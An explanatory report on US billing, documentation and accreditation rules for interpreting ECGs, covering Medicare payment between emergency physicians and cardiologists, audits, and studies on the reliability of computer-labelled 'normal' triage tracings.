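But the federal standard has a loophole, because Medicare compares the report with a specialist's. In 2004 a subscriber in South Dakota asked about doctors who thought they only had to state their agreement with the machine reading and sign. ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert's *John Hancock Might Not Cut It for EKGs* replied that an insurer applying CPT strictly would probably refuse such a claim. Under Medicare, however, if the hospital's cardiologists also just sign the machine reading with a note that they agree,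 the same practice by emergency physicians "should not be problematic". The minimum therefore depends on how thoroughly the local specialists document their own readings, and it falls if they write less.

### Four notes on one tracing

Suppose a 72-year-old woman comes to an emergency department short of breath. The machine prints "atrial fibrillation with rapid ventricular response", a rate of 132, a normal axis, a QRS width of 88 milliseconds and a corrected QT interval of 440. There is no PR interval, because atrial fibrillation has no P waves to measure from. The emergency physician looks at the tracing, and she might then document it in one of four ways:

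1. She signs and dates the printout.
2. She writes "Agree with computer" and signs.
3. She writes "ECG normal" and signs.
4. She writes: "Agree with atrial fibrillation, rate about 130. Normal axis, QRS and QTc. No ST elevation or depression. New since March, when she was in sinus rhythm. Probably explains her breathlessness." She signs and dates it.

The table applies the rules above to each note, assuming the ECG was medically necessary and nobody else has billed for reading it. "Unclear" means the rule as written could support either result.

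| Rule | Signature only | "Agree with computer" | "ECG normal" | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMS manual | Probably refused | Unclear | Refused | Accepted |
| WPS | Refused | Accepted | Probably refused | Accepted |
| CIGNA | Refused | Refused | Refused | Accepted |
| Palmetto GBA | Probably refused | Probably refused | Probably refused | Accepted |
| Novitas | Probably refused | Probably refused | Refused | Accepted |
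| Priority Health | Refused | Unclear | Refused | Accepted |
| Blue Cross NC | Probably refused | Unclear | Probably refused | Accepted |

A signature alone is unlikely to qualify, even though it is the closest of the four notes to the "Sign & Close" button that finishes an ECG in an electronic system. Medicare's older guidance on documenting visits supports this. *EKG interpretation*, a thread on a forum for medical coders, quotes the passage that lets a physician document a review by initialing and dating a test report. Initials that show a review can hardly show the further step of interpretation. The contributor who quoted the passage would not bill for initials alone but would accept a printout on which the physician had specifically stated agreement.

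The note "ECG normal" is the most revealing because it contradicts the machine's reading of atrial fibrillation. The physician may be right, since electrical interference can make a normal rhythm look like atrial fibrillation to a program. Nearly every payer would still refuse the note, even though a correction is the most valuable thing a reader can contribute. To be paid, she would have to write something like "Disagree with atrial fibrillation; sinus rhythm, rate 84, interference on the baseline". Alternatively, she may have missed the arrhythmia because she types "ECG normal" for every patient out of habit. The payers' insistence on detail is sensible here, because a fuller note would show which had happened.

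A slightly more lenient contractor policy, quoted in AAPC's *Electrocardiogram (ECG or EKG)*, rejects "ECG normal" in a visit note when no tracing accompanies it, but allows physicians to write the interpretation on the tracing itself. An auditor who has the tracing can at least check the interpretation against it.

The full description passes everywhere, but the physician could have copied the rhythm, rate, axis and intervals from the printout without looking at the waveform. Only the comparison with March and the link to the patient's breathlessness are not on the printout, and a busy physician could take even the comparison from an old report. When the machine is right, a careful reader has little to add to its measurements, so a payer that wants evidence of thought would learn more from the comparison and the link to breathlessness than from retyped intervals.

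### What an auditor can see

Contractors usually pay for an ECG reading without seeing the report. The claim gives the code, the date, the diagnosis and the physician's identity, and the report stays in the chart unless the contractor asks for it. When a contractor receives only one claim for interpreting an emergency ECG, CMS tells it to presume that the reading was a service to the patient rather than a quality check, and to pay if the test was necessary. In the manual's example, a radiologist reports an emergency X-ray two days after the treating physician has sent the patient home, and the contractor pays the radiologist without having to investigate the purpose of the reading.

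If the contractor asks for the record, an auditor sees a tracing, measurements, diagnostic statements and a signature. On paper, the machine's words are at least recognisable. In an electronic chart, the final report may show the software's statements above the physician's name without indicating who wrote what. Because those statements cover rhythm, rate, axis, intervals and ST segments, they meet the minimum of three elements out of seven before the physician opens the file. An auditor working from a checklist could pass the report, even though a signature alone is not enough under most of the payers' policies.

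The best published figures on missing reports come from radiology. *Medicare Payments for Diagnostic Radiology Services in Emergency Departments*, a 2011 report from the inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG), examined claims that Medicare had paid in 2008. Documentation was insufficient for 19% of CT and MRI claims, worth $29 million, and 14% of X-ray claims, worth $9 million. Some of these records had no physician's order. For 12% of CT and MRI claims and 8.2% of X-ray claims, the records had nothing to show that anyone had interpreted the image.

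The inspector general also compared the reports with guidelines from the American College of Radiology. Of the X-ray reports, 71% fell short on at least one point, as did 69% of the CT and MRI reports. But CMS had set no required elements for a report, so departing from the guidelines was not in itself an error. Medicare recovers money much more readily when there is no report than when the report lacks detail.

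An audit of this kind would probably find fewer faults in ECGs, even if physicians neglected just as many of them. If a radiologist never reads a CT scan, the chart obviously lacks findings. An unread ECG is harder to spot because the machine has already put a page of findings in the chart, and only the physician's signature is missing, which takes a second to add. The comparison is limited because the claims are from 2008 and many hospitals have changed their record systems since then.

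Medicare contractors' own reviews have focused on the same kind of gap. Noridian's *Electrocardiogram, tracing only, CPT® 93005* reports on claims for ECG recordings that the contractor checked before payment from October to December 2023. Noridian refused claims mainly because providers had not returned the records within 45 days or had sent incomplete ones. Those claims were for the tracing alone, so they reveal little about how physicians write interpretations. Part B Insider's *Medicare Errors* describes an earlier review by Highmark Medicare Services, which handled physicians' claims in five states. Most of the "insufficient documentation" errors Highmark found were due to a missing valid signature or a test without a valid order.

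These reviewers counted missing orders, signatures, records and reports. Their published results do not count wrong readings or signatures on tracings that nobody had looked at. Practices respond to the errors that auditors count. Steve Verno, who directed billing for an emergency physicians' group in Florida, advised coders to return an ECG note to the physician if it lacked detail, and noted that physicians can amend a record afterwards. The patient gets a second look if the physician opens the tracing again, but gains nothing if she fills in the missing items from the printout, even though the practice gets its fee.

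A physician who signs and bills for an interpretation is stating that she carried it out. CGS, a Medicare contractor, enforces that meaning. Its *Signatures* accepts "Electronically signed by" and "Reviewed by", but treats "Signed but not read" and "Signed before reading" as errors. Its *Acceptable Methods of Signing Records/Test Orders and Findings* also rejects systems that sign entries automatically before the provider can review them. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knowingly bills the government for work not done owes three times the loss, plus a penalty of more than $10,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth, and a colleague who knows what happened can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

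A physician who clears a worklist without opening the tracings faces a serious threat, because a single false-claim penalty would wipe out the fees from more than a thousand readings. But the signatures that CGS refuses are mostly those accompanied by an open admission of the problem, and a physician who signs unread tracings in the ordinary way leaves a record that looks the same as a careful colleague's. The law also sets no minimum reading time, so a physician who glances at the waveform for two seconds has read it, and her claim is probably true. Warnings to ECG billers about false claims can also concern diagnosis codes. AAPC's *7 Tips to Boost ECG Payments* cautions against choosing a code that Medicare covers when the patient's record does not support it.

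A physician who corrects a machine reading, for example by changing "right bundle branch block" to "paced rhythm", has almost certainly looked at the tracing. A signature alone is weaker evidence. One unchanged report proves nothing, because the machine may have been right, but a long run of them may mean the physician is not reading the tracings. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai altered nearly a third of machine readings, so a reader there who had signed 5,000 ECGs and changed 20 would deserve a closer look. An auditor checking one claim at a time cannot see that pattern. A hospital that keeps both the original machine readings and the signed versions can, but none of the payers' documentation rules described here requires the comparison.

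## Which reading is paid in the emergency department

Several physicians may read the same emergency ECG, and more than one could write a report that meets Medicare's standard. At the Massachusetts hospital that Deutsch and colleagues studied, a technician or nurse records the ECG at triage and immediately shows it to an attending emergency physician, who checks it for a heart attack. The treating physician then looks at it again in the chart, and a cardiologist later enters the final reading. Medicare normally pays for only one of these readings. The current rule dates from 1996, and most of the debate that led to it was about X-rays.

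### The old policy and the Inspector General

Until then, the fee for reading an X-ray went to the hospital's radiologist, and the fee for reading an ECG went to its cardiologist. HCFA considered the emergency physician's reading part of the visit. It told carriers in its manual that a radiologist's second reading "almost always constitutes patient care", even if the patient had already left, because the hospital could call the patient back.

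The main evidence against this assumption came from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare's Reimbursement for Interpretations of Hospital Emergency Room X-Rays* (1993). Investigators randomly sampled X-ray readings for which Medicare had paid radiologists in 1990 and obtained usable records for 356 emergency patients. In 158 cases, the radiologist had clearly read the X-ray at least a day after the patient left. None of those readings changed the treatment, and no hospital called a patient back. The emergency physician had asked for a radiologist's reading before deciding what to do in only one of the 356 cases. The investigators recommended that Medicare pay for a second reading only when the treating physician requested it before discharge. They estimated that Medicare had allowed at least $20.4 million in 1990 for second readings that did not meet this condition.

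Finding no changes in 158 cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, so it does not prove that late readings are useless. Emergency directors at 18 hospitals told the investigators that slightly under 2% of radiologists' re-readings led to a recall. The sample also excluded admitted patients, who are usually the sickest. An ECG study with the same design would have excluded most patients with heart attacks.

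HCFA objected that the recommendation would penalise smaller hospitals, which had no radiologist on duty at night, and that the claim form did not show whether anyone had requested the second reading. It also argued that emergency physicians would probably demand a fee of their own if radiologists lost theirs, reducing the savings. HCFA recalled that Medicare had once paid for whichever reading was "most meaningful", and that sorting out the competing claims had been "an administrative nightmare". Two years later it adopted a quite similar rule.

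### Specialists against emergency physicians

In July 1995 CMS, then called HCFA, published *Medicare Program; Revisions to Payment Policies Under the Physician Fee Schedule*, which proposed paying for the reading that helped to diagnose or treat the emergency patient, whichever physician made it. In the final rule of 8 December, the agency summarised and answered the comments it had received.

Radiologists opposed every part of the proposal. They argued mainly that they had better training, and some wanted Medicare to require board certification from anyone who billed for reading an X-ray. Cardiologists sent fewer comments but made the same case for ECGs. The agency replied that, under Medicare law, payment depends on whether a service is covered and necessary and whether the physician has a licence. Congress had set special qualifications for reading mammograms, but not for X-rays or ECGs.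 The agency held to this position afterwards. In a letter to emergency physicians, *CMS (then HCFA) memo regarding X-Ray/EKG Interpretations in the ED* (Kay, 1996), it explained that it did not want to imply that only a radiologist could write a payable report.

The specialists had a stronger argument about unexpected findings. One commenter described a patient with a chest injury whose emergency physician sees the broken ribs on an X-ray but misses a lung tumour. The agency answered that the X-ray's main purpose was to assess the injury, but agreed that Medicare should pay both physicians if the radiologist found the tumour. Similarly, a physician checking an ECG for a heart attack may overlook a long QT interval, which raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

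Emergency physicians wanted the fee in almost every case. They argued that Medicare was withholding payment from the people who made life-saving decisions based on these tests, and some called this unethical. Medicare refused, reasoning that a specialist who reported in time to guide treatment had earned the fee, and that some emergency physicians preferred to leave the final reading and paperwork to a specialist.

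A cardiologist is probably the better reader of a difficult ECG, but emergency treatment depends on the reading that someone makes in the first few minutes. Emergency physicians therefore have a stronger claim to the fee for ECGs than for many X-rays, because a blocked artery needs treatment at once, while a hairline fracture can often wait until morning.

Some commenters proposed paying both physicians by splitting the fee, but the agency thought this unworkable because a carrier would not know whether a second claim was coming. One commenter suggested paying both through separate codes for the emergency reading and the over-read, to reflect their different purposes. The agency referred that commenter to the panel that writes CPT codes. Today both physicians would still bill an ECG reading under the same code, 93010.

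The agency also rejected the Inspector General's recommendation because it would have left many X-ray readings unpaid. The agency believed that Medicare should pay one physician for reading each X-ray.

### How contractors choose between claims

Under a rule covering services from 1 January 1996, Medicare pays for one interpretation of each emergency X-ray or ECG, and contractors no longer favour a claim because of the physician's specialty. If two physicians bill, the contractor should pay for the reading that directly contributed to diagnosis and treatment. A cardiologist's reading qualifies if it is made during the patient's care, and it can be phoned to the emergency physician if a written report follows. Radiologists had wanted any reading within 12 to 24 hours to count as timely, but the agency refused because a claims reviewer could not judge timeliness in every case.

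HCFA converted this policy into instructions for contractors in HCFA's *Medicare Carriers Manual Part 3*. The examples in the manual concern a chest X-ray, but the same rules apply to an ECG:

| Claims the contractor receives | What the contractor does |
|---|---|
| Only the cardiologist's, for a reading two days after the visit | Pays the cardiologist |
| The emergency physician's, then the cardiologist's for a later reading | Pays the emergency physician and denies the cardiologist's claim as quality control |
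| The cardiologist's for a later reading, then the emergency physician's | Pays the cardiologist, then pays the emergency physician if that reading guided treatment and recovers the first payment |
| Both, when the cardiologist reported in time to guide treatment | Pays the cardiologist and denies the emergency physician's claim |
| Both, when the cardiologist documents a changed diagnosis and adds modifier 77 | Pays both |

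"Quality control" means that the second reading was a service to the hospital rather than to the patient, because the hospital wants to check its emergency physicians' work. The hospital then has to pay for it, although in 1995 Medicare took such costs into account when it set hospitals' payments. Calling the cardiologist's reading the hospital's "official interpretation" does not change who receives the fee.

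The last row of the table is unusual because the fee normally doesn't depend on what the reader finds. Once an emergency physician has billed for reading an ECG, a cardiologist who reads it the next day is paid nothing for agreeing and the full fee for documenting a different diagnosis. Medicare therefore pays when an over-read finds a mistake, which is its most valuable result, but not for the many uneventful readings needed to find one.

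In practice, the order in which claims arrive may matter more than who helped the patient. Palmetto GBA's *X-rays or EKGs Furnished to Emergency Room Patients* (2020) explains that the contractor pays the first claim it processes and marks the second as a possible duplicate. The contractor denies the second claim unless records show that the reading came in time to be useful. An emergency physician who bills second must send in paperwork to collect about eight dollars, and many probably don't bother.

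### The late reading that nobody contests

A contractor that receives only one claim for a necessary ECG pays it without asking when the physician read the tracing. The agency had practical reasons for this. A claim does not show whether a reading influenced treatment, so to check, contractors would have had to request medical records over very small payments. Many small hospitals sent their X-rays elsewhere for reading or had a radiologist only on certain days. The agency also expected that some emergency physicians would never bill.

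The same reading can therefore count as patient care or quality control, depending on whether another physician submits a claim. In its guidance, Palmetto GBA tells physicians that readings made hours or days after the patient's care do not meet the policy, but it also repeats the manual's example of paying for a reading made two days later.

HHS OIG criticised this inconsistency in its 2011 report on emergency imaging. It estimated that, for 16% of the X-rays paid for in 2008, a physician did the reading after the patient had left, at a cost of more than $10 million. It could not easily establish the timing for another 25% because the records were incomplete. The report recommended a single standard for all claims, requiring a reading to take place during the patient's care or meet some other test of usefulness. CMS disagreed, arguing that diagnosis and treatment can continue after an emergency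 visit, so a later reading may still contribute to them.

CMS had a reasonable argument, since a patient with chest pain may see her own doctor two days later, and a cardiologist's report could change what that doctor does. But contractors don't check whether a late reading affects care either, for example by prompting a call to the patient. They pay for it even if nobody opens it.

Medicare also asks hospitals to agree with their physicians on who will bill, so that it receives only one claim for each test. Contractors consider which reading helped the patient only when they receive more than one claim, so such an agreement avoids that review. If the medical staff agree that cardiologists will bill for every ECG, Medicare pays them for every necessary one, however late they read it. Specialists seem to have kept the work for X-rays. The inspector general found that radiologists still accounted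 for 97% of paid readings of emergency X-rays in 2008, twelve years after Medicare stopped using specialty to decide which reading to pay for. The inspector general did not examine ECGs, which emergency physicians may bill for more often than for X-rays.

### Whether a "normal" ECG can wait

The comments and replies in the 1995 rule never mention the diagnosis that an ECG machine prints. The agency assumed that a physician would read an emergency patient's tracing promptly, and debated only which physician to pay. Since then, some emergency physicians have questioned whether anyone needs to look immediately at an ECG that the software classifies as normal. They are concerned about interruptions, because staff trying to meet the 10-minute target for chest pain bring tracings to a physician all day, often while the physician is treating someone else.

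*Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms* (Hughes, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) examined software readings of triage ECGs at a single hospital. According to an abstract quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, the study collected 855 ECGs over 16 weeks, and the software read 222 of them (26%) as normal. Hughes and colleagues concluded that such ECGs were unlikely to contain anything that would change a patient's triage. *Triage ECGs*, on the emergency medicine site REBEL EM, described delaying the physician's reading of these ECGs as a feasible way to reduce interruptions, but noted that the study was small and stressed that it did not support skipping that reading.

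Deutsch and colleagues ran a larger study at their hospital between June 2018 and October 2021, with a break of about 18 months during the pandemic. It included 2,275 triage ECGs that GE's Marquette 12SL software had labelled "normal" or "otherwise normal". The second label covers findings such as a slow but regular heartbeat. Cardiologists unaware of the study read the same tracings. They agreed with the software on 96.7% and disagreed on 74, but found no ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), a heart attack pattern that calls for immediate treatment. No patient left the hospital with a diagnosis of any heart attack or of unstable heart disease. The researchers calculated that, allowing for chance, at least 99.6% of patients with these labels would be free of STEMI.

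About 40% of triage ECGs at this hospital carried one of the two labels, and the department sees about 8,000 patients with chest pain a year. If physicians read those patients' normal ECGs only when they saw the patient, they could avoid roughly 3,200 interruptions a year.

The study has important limits, though. An emergency physician looked at every tracing immediately, so no ECG waited for review. The patients were at low risk, with a median age of 47, and the hospital sent 98.6% of them home. In such a group, it is easy for a high proportion of "normal" labels to be correct. If five of 1,000 patients were having a heart attack, a machine that called every ECG normal would be right 99.5% of the time. The researchers did not follow patients after the visit or collect abnormal readings, so they could not say what share of heart attacks the software catches. They tested one program at one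 hospital.

McLaren, an emergency physician in Toronto, and his colleagues (2023) reviewed seven years of patients for whom emergency staff had called in the catheterisation team. Of the 394 who had an artery that needed treatment, 16 (4.1%) had a first ECG that the software had labelled normal or otherwise normal. The emergency physician recognised the heart attack on more than a third of these "normal" tracings, and those patients had their arteries reopened sooner, according to Relias Media's *Computer Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*. The review excludes patients whose heart attack nobody recognised in time to call the team, so the software's true miss rate may be higher.

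The two studies could both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. Suppose a department records 10,000 triage ECGs a year, the software labels 4,000 of them normal, and 50 patients have a blocked artery. If the software labels 4.1% of those 50 patients' ECGs normal, it misses about two patients, which is one miss per 2,000 normal labels. A study of 2,275 normal labels would then have about a one in three chance of finding no misses.

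They also disagree about what counts as a miss. Deutsch and colleagues looked for STEMI, a pattern on the tracing, while McLaren and his allies are concerned with any blocked artery, whether or not the pattern appears. About a third of blocked arteries do not produce the pattern on the first ECG, according to the review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory* (2026). McLaren objects that the reassuring studies were short and measured the software against cardiologists' readings or emergency procedures instead of patient outcomes. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledged that their study did not address blocked arteries without the STEMI pattern.

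*Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage* (Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues, 2024) was another reassuring study, published in a Canadian journal. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, run by the Minneapolis emergency physician Stephen Smith, accused the researchers of trusting the printed reading despite an artery that proved to be blocked.

Smith has also published a collection of counterexamples. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal" by Conventional Algorithms* (Karim, Helseth and colleagues, 2025) describes 42 patients with serious heart attacks who each had at least one ECG before treatment that conventional software labeled normal. In 26 of them, the artery was completely blocked. In at least one case, the software was Marquette 12SL, the program in the Massachusetts study.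 A newer AI model detected the blockage on 29 of the 37 first ECGs that conventional software had labeled normal.

These cases show that the label can be wrong, but not how often it is. Most came from Smith's blog, and the researchers included only patients whose heart attack Smith had recognised on the tracing. They did not test the AI model on healthy patients, so the study gives no false alarm rate, and one author works for the company that makes the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes* (2026) reports that an AI model found about 81% of blocked arteries in a broader international study, compared with about 33% for the STEMI criteria, but the researchers did not test whether it speeds up treatment.

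An immediate look by a physician would not catch every case either. Emergency physicians recognised only some of the heart attacks behind McLaren's "normal" tracings, and Karim and colleagues concede that many of these signs are too subtle for most emergency physicians to spot. The case for waiting therefore depends mainly on how long the wait is. Waiting does little harm if a physician sees the patient within half an hour, but in a crowded department where patients wait for hours, the few with a blocked artery could lose much heart muscle.

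Medicare's payment rule gives hospitals no reason to keep the immediate check of triage ECGs, because the check earns no separate fee. If a hospital stopped checking ECGs labelled normal by the software, the treating physician could still write a report later and bill for it. If nobody in the emergency department wrote one, Medicare would pay a cardiologist the usual fee for reading the tracing two days later.

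## Hospital accreditation, reading privileges and signed records

Medicare pays only hospitals that meet federal standards called the conditions of participation, which cover areas such as nursing and record-keeping. A hospital can show that it meets them by passing a state inspection or by earning accreditation from a private body. The best known of these bodies, the Joint Commission, accredits more than 80% of US health care organisations by its own count. Neither the federal conditions nor the Joint Commission's current standards require a hospital to have a cardiologist over-read its ECGs, although some clinicians and billing staff believe that accreditation does. Both do give hospitals reasons to write such a rule for themselves.

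### What the federal conditions require

The condition on medical records, 42 CFR 482.24, comes closest to requiring a signature on an ECG. It requires every entry in a patient's record to be legible, complete, and "dated, timed, and authenticated", on paper or electronically, by whoever is responsible for providing or evaluating the service. Authenticating an entry means signing it in a way that identifies the author. The wording has not changed since at least the 2015 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Joint Commission's *Hospital Crosswalk*, which sets each federal condition beside the matching accreditation standard, reproduces the text.

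The technician provides the ECG recording, and the clinician who reads it evaluates it. The regulation does not require that clinician to be a cardiologist, or even a physician. An emergency physician who writes "ECG: atrial fibrillation, rate 130, no ST changes" in her signed, dated and timed note seems to satisfy the condition without an over-read.

The regulation does not settle whether an unsigned machine reading is an incomplete entry, since it leaves the details to "hospital policies and procedures". Software cannot take responsibility for an entry, so if a printout with diagnostic statements enters the chart unsigned, an inspector could call the entry incomplete. The hospital could reply that the printout is raw data, like a strip from a bedside monitor, and that the physician's note is the entry.

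The rules are more explicit about imaging. The Joint Commission's standard on the content of records, RC.12.01.01, lists "records of radiology and nuclear medicine services, including signed interpretation reports". It also lists laboratory reports, vital signs and assessment findings, but not ECGs. A hospital could file an ECG under several of the general headings, but signed interpretations appear only in the entry for imaging.

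The deadline is also loose. Federal rules require hospitals to complete records "promptly" but allow up to 30 days after discharge, and the Joint Commission uses the same limit. If a woman with chest pain goes home on 1 March, a cardiologist could sign her ECG on 30 March and the hospital would still be within the 30-day limit.

### The rewritten standards

The Joint Commission rewrote its hospital standards, effective 1 January 2026. In its newsletter, the Joint Commission (2025) said it had cut 48% of the detailed requirements it used to check compliance with the federal conditions, and had taken the wording of the rest directly from the regulations. It moved most requirements that go further than federal law into a new chapter of National Performance Goals. It described the changes as substantial but said they introduced "no new concepts".

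WikEM's *Harbor*, a set of notes for hospital staff awaiting an inspection, lists the 14 goals, which include staffing, infection control, medication management and imaging safety. None is about reading ECGs. The new manual prints the regulation number under each requirement that comes from federal law, so a hospital can check whether a supposed accreditation rule has a federal source.

The standards on medical records did not change in substance. RC.11.01.01 requires hospitals to have policies for "signed, dated, and timed medical record entries" that the responsible person authenticates, and RC.11.02.01 requires a system that reliably identifies each author. An inspector applying them to an ECG can check for a name and a time, but neither standard covers how the reader reached the diagnosis.

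### Who may read ECGs

A hospital's medical staff, meaning the physicians and other practitioners admitted to practise there, governs itself through bylaws, which the hospital's governing body must approve. Under 42 CFR 482.22, the bylaws must include "criteria for determining the privileges" of each practitioner and a procedure for applying them. Hospitals grant ECG reading privileges through this process. Joint Commission standard MS.14.01.01 repeats the regulation's requirements almost word for word.

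The federal conditions require a hospital to judge applicants on character, competence, training, experience and judgement, and it may not make privileges depend "solely" on certification by a specialty body. A hospital that reserved ECG reading for board-certified cardiologists and considered only the certificate would break this rule. It could instead reserve the work for physicians with long training in ECGs and recent practice, which in many hospitals would select much the same people.

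Some hospitals send their tracings to cardiologists elsewhere. If the arrangement counts as telemedicine, the hospital may rely on the distant organisation's privileging decisions, provided a written agreement meets several conditions. The reader must hold privileges at the distant site and a licence that the patient's state recognises. The hospital must also review the reader's work and report back, at a minimum, any complaints and any harm to patients resulting from the service. A missed finding that nobody notices would not be reported as either, so the minimum report would omit errors that an over-read is meant to catch.

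### How a general duty becomes a local rule

A hospital's cardiology department might draft a policy under which the emergency physician's reading guides treatment at first, and a member of a panel of physicians with ECG privileges then signs a final reading within 24 hours. Every six months, a colleague would re-read 30 tracings from each panel member. The medical staff would adopt the policy and the governing body would approve it.

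No federal rule sets a 24-hour deadline or requires a panel. But the medical staff must enforce its own bylaws, and staff must sign records in line with hospital policy. An inspector who finds an ECG still unsigned after three days could therefore cite a hospital whose policy sets a 24-hour deadline, but not one whose policy allows a week. This gives cautious administrators a reason to set deadlines they can easily meet, even where shorter ones would serve patients better.

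Hospitals differ in who reads ECGs under these rules. The hospital in the automatic triage study has cardiology over-read other departments' ECGs. At Chino Valley, a hospital described in *Reimbursement for Emergency Department Electrocardiography and Radiograph Interpretations*, emergency physicians read all the ECGs. Billing for those readings brought in $91,025 in 2003, or about $6 for each hour a physician was on duty.

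The periodic check in the example would be weak. If a panel member misses something important on 2% of tracings, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no misses. Bringing that chance below 5% would take about 150 tracings. The colleague would also have to read each tracing before seeing the signed report, because a reader who has seen the first opinion is likely to lean towards it. A hospital could improve its chance of finding misses by sampling only tracings where the signed report matches the machine reading, since a physician who signs without looking leaves every machine error in place.

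### Where the belief in compulsory over-reading comes from

Newsletters for billing staff have repeated at least two versions of the belief. Cardiology Coding Alert's *Maximize Reimbursement for ECG Overreads* said the Joint Commission "requires hospitals to do ECG overreads", with a cardiologist reviewing each tracing a few days later. In ED Coding and Reimbursement Alert, Susan Reese, a coding director in San Antonio, said the requirement was only "a random sampling" and that some hospitals mandate over-reads themselves. Both newsletters used the accreditor's old initials, JCAHO, which it dropped in 2007, so the advice is probably about two decades old.

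The Joint Commission revises its standards often, so an earlier edition of the accreditation manual may have come closer to what they described. In any case, the sampling version probably arose because accreditors expect hospitals to keep checking whether physicians are competent in the work they have privileges for. Having a cardiologist re-read a sample of ECGs is an obvious way to do that, and staff could easily come to describe this common method as the requirement itself.

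The belief that a full over-read is required could have grown out of local policy. A hospital may get in trouble with the Joint Commission if cardiology has not signed an ECG, but only because the hospital's own rules require that signature. The explicit requirement for signed radiology reports may have added to the confusion, since hospitals often handle ECGs and imaging together.

When Medicare counts an over-read as quality control, cardiologists have to seek payment from the hospital, and their case is stronger if an outside body requires the work. Reese noted that cardiologists were unhappy to see emergency physicians collect the fee while hospitals still required the cardiologists to over-read.

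The question also comes up outside hospitals. A member of NAOHP, an occupational health association, asked whether any standard required cardiologists to read ECGs, because the member's programme had trained clinicians on site but still sent tracings for over-reading. NAOHP replied in *Member question* that no universal standard required this for routine ECGs in occupational medicine.

### The ten-minute target and cardiac accreditation

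For patients with chest pain, the standard that most affects the reading comes from cardiology guidelines. The American Heart Association's target is to record the ECG and have a physician interpret it within 10 minutes of arrival. Suppose a man arrives at 10:00, a nurse records his ECG at 10:07, and the machine prints "normal ECG" within seconds. The hospital meets the target if a physician reads the ECG at 10:09, but misses it if she is busy with another patient until 10:15, even though the machine reading was ready on time.

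The deadlines that apply to the same tracing differ enormously:

| Rule or target | What has to happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain guideline | A physician interprets the ECG | 10 minutes |
| Hospital policy in the example above | A panel member signs the final reading | 24 hours |
| Federal condition and Joint Commission standard on records | The hospital completes the record | 30 days after discharge |

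The record standards for ordinary hospital accreditation do not include the 10-minute target. Hospitals that want recognition for heart care face closer scrutiny from the American College of Cardiology, which accredits chest pain centres, or the Joint Commission, which certifies comprehensive cardiac centres. For the Joint Commission's certificate, a hospital must be able to open blocked arteries at any hour and send data to at least six registries, national databases that let hospitals compare their treatment and results. Four are compulsory, including one for heart attacks.

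The Joint Commission's *Comprehensive Cardiac Center Certification Review Process Guide* (2025) describes the certification visit. Each reviewer follows the care of at least ten patients through the hospital, using their records and talking to staff. Reviewers also check the files of up to ten or so practitioners, usually including a cardiologist and an emergency physician, for current licences, training and recent performance evaluations. They discuss how the centre monitors delays and misdiagnoses. The guide does not list ECG over-reads among the items to check, but a reviewer following a patient with chest pain could still ask who read the first tracing and when, so hospitals have good reason to record both.

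The Joint Commission had earlier introduced outpatient measures, five of which affected emergency departments. Linda Hanold, who ran its quality measurement department, explained in *ED Accreditation Update* that the measures were meant to help hospitals track their own performance over time. To track how quickly physicians read ECGs, a hospital needs a recorded time for each reading, and it has no such record when a physician glances at a tracing and hands it back.

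### A stamp on the tracing

At Tucson Medical Center in Arizona, a company that extracts chart data for a cardiac registry found no physician's interpretation time on roughly 40% to 50% of the relevant ECGs. Staff checked how the tracings reached the emergency physicians and confirmed that the physicians were receiving them. The hospital then made a rubber stamp with spaces for the date, the time, a choice between "STEMI" and "No STEMI", and the physician's signature. Jensen and Wade, who coordinate safety and cardiac services there, presented the case at the American College of Cardiology's Quality Summit in 2024.

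In May 2023, before the stamp was in use, 20 of 44 ECGs (45%) met the requirement of the American College of Cardiology's Chest Pain–MI Registry. With the stamp in use, 42 of 44 met it in July and 44 of 45 in December. The hospital already had a way to supply interpretation times when the registry began to require them in early 2024.

Jensen and Wade credit the stamp with safer care and better outcomes, but their figures show only that documentation improved. Since physicians were already receiving the tracings, they had probably read most of the ECGs that lacked a time in May. The results do not include the times themselves, so they cannot show whether physicians read ECGs faster or how many met the 10-minute target.

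A completed stamp is good evidence that a named physician had the tracing and recorded a judgment about the most urgent diagnosis. It is weaker evidence of when this happened, because the physician writes the time by hand and could fill it in later. It does not show how long the physician looked at the tracing. "No STEMI" and a signature would not normally satisfy Medicare's requirements for a paid interpretation.

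The stamp still has an advantage over a button that accepts the machine's report. The physician has to choose between two empty boxes, so the hospital can later compare her choice with the machine reading and the cardiologist's report. With enough stamped ECGs, it could calculate each reader's error rate, at least for STEMI. But the stamp covers only STEMI, and some blocked arteries do not show that pattern, so a hurried physician could correctly tick "No STEMI" and look no further.

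### How much practice a reader needs

A hospital that grants reading privileges has to decide what counts as competence. The Joint Commission wants the decision to be "an objective, evidence-based process". It does not specify what evidence of current competence to collect, according to ACEP's *Joint Commission Frequently Asked Questions*. Hospitals therefore tend to set minimum numbers of readings. For example, a hospital might require 500 supervised readings before granting privileges and 100 a year afterwards.

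*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review by Salerno and colleagues, covered studies of training, accuracy and patient outcomes published from 1966 to 2002. It found no evidence establishing a minimum number of readings for gaining or keeping the skill, and most of the standards that professional bodies had proposed rested on expert consensus. Physicians of every specialty and level of training often made errors when judged against expert readers, and so did software. Cardiologists also disagreed substantially with one another.

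The review found that wrong interpretations seldom harmed patients, which weakens the case for universal over-reading. One likely reason is that physicians usually also consider the patient's symptoms, blood tests and often a second tracing, any of which can expose a mistake. But rare harm can still matter because hospitals record so many ECGs. The studies are also more than twenty years old, and many measured agreement with experts without following patients for long.

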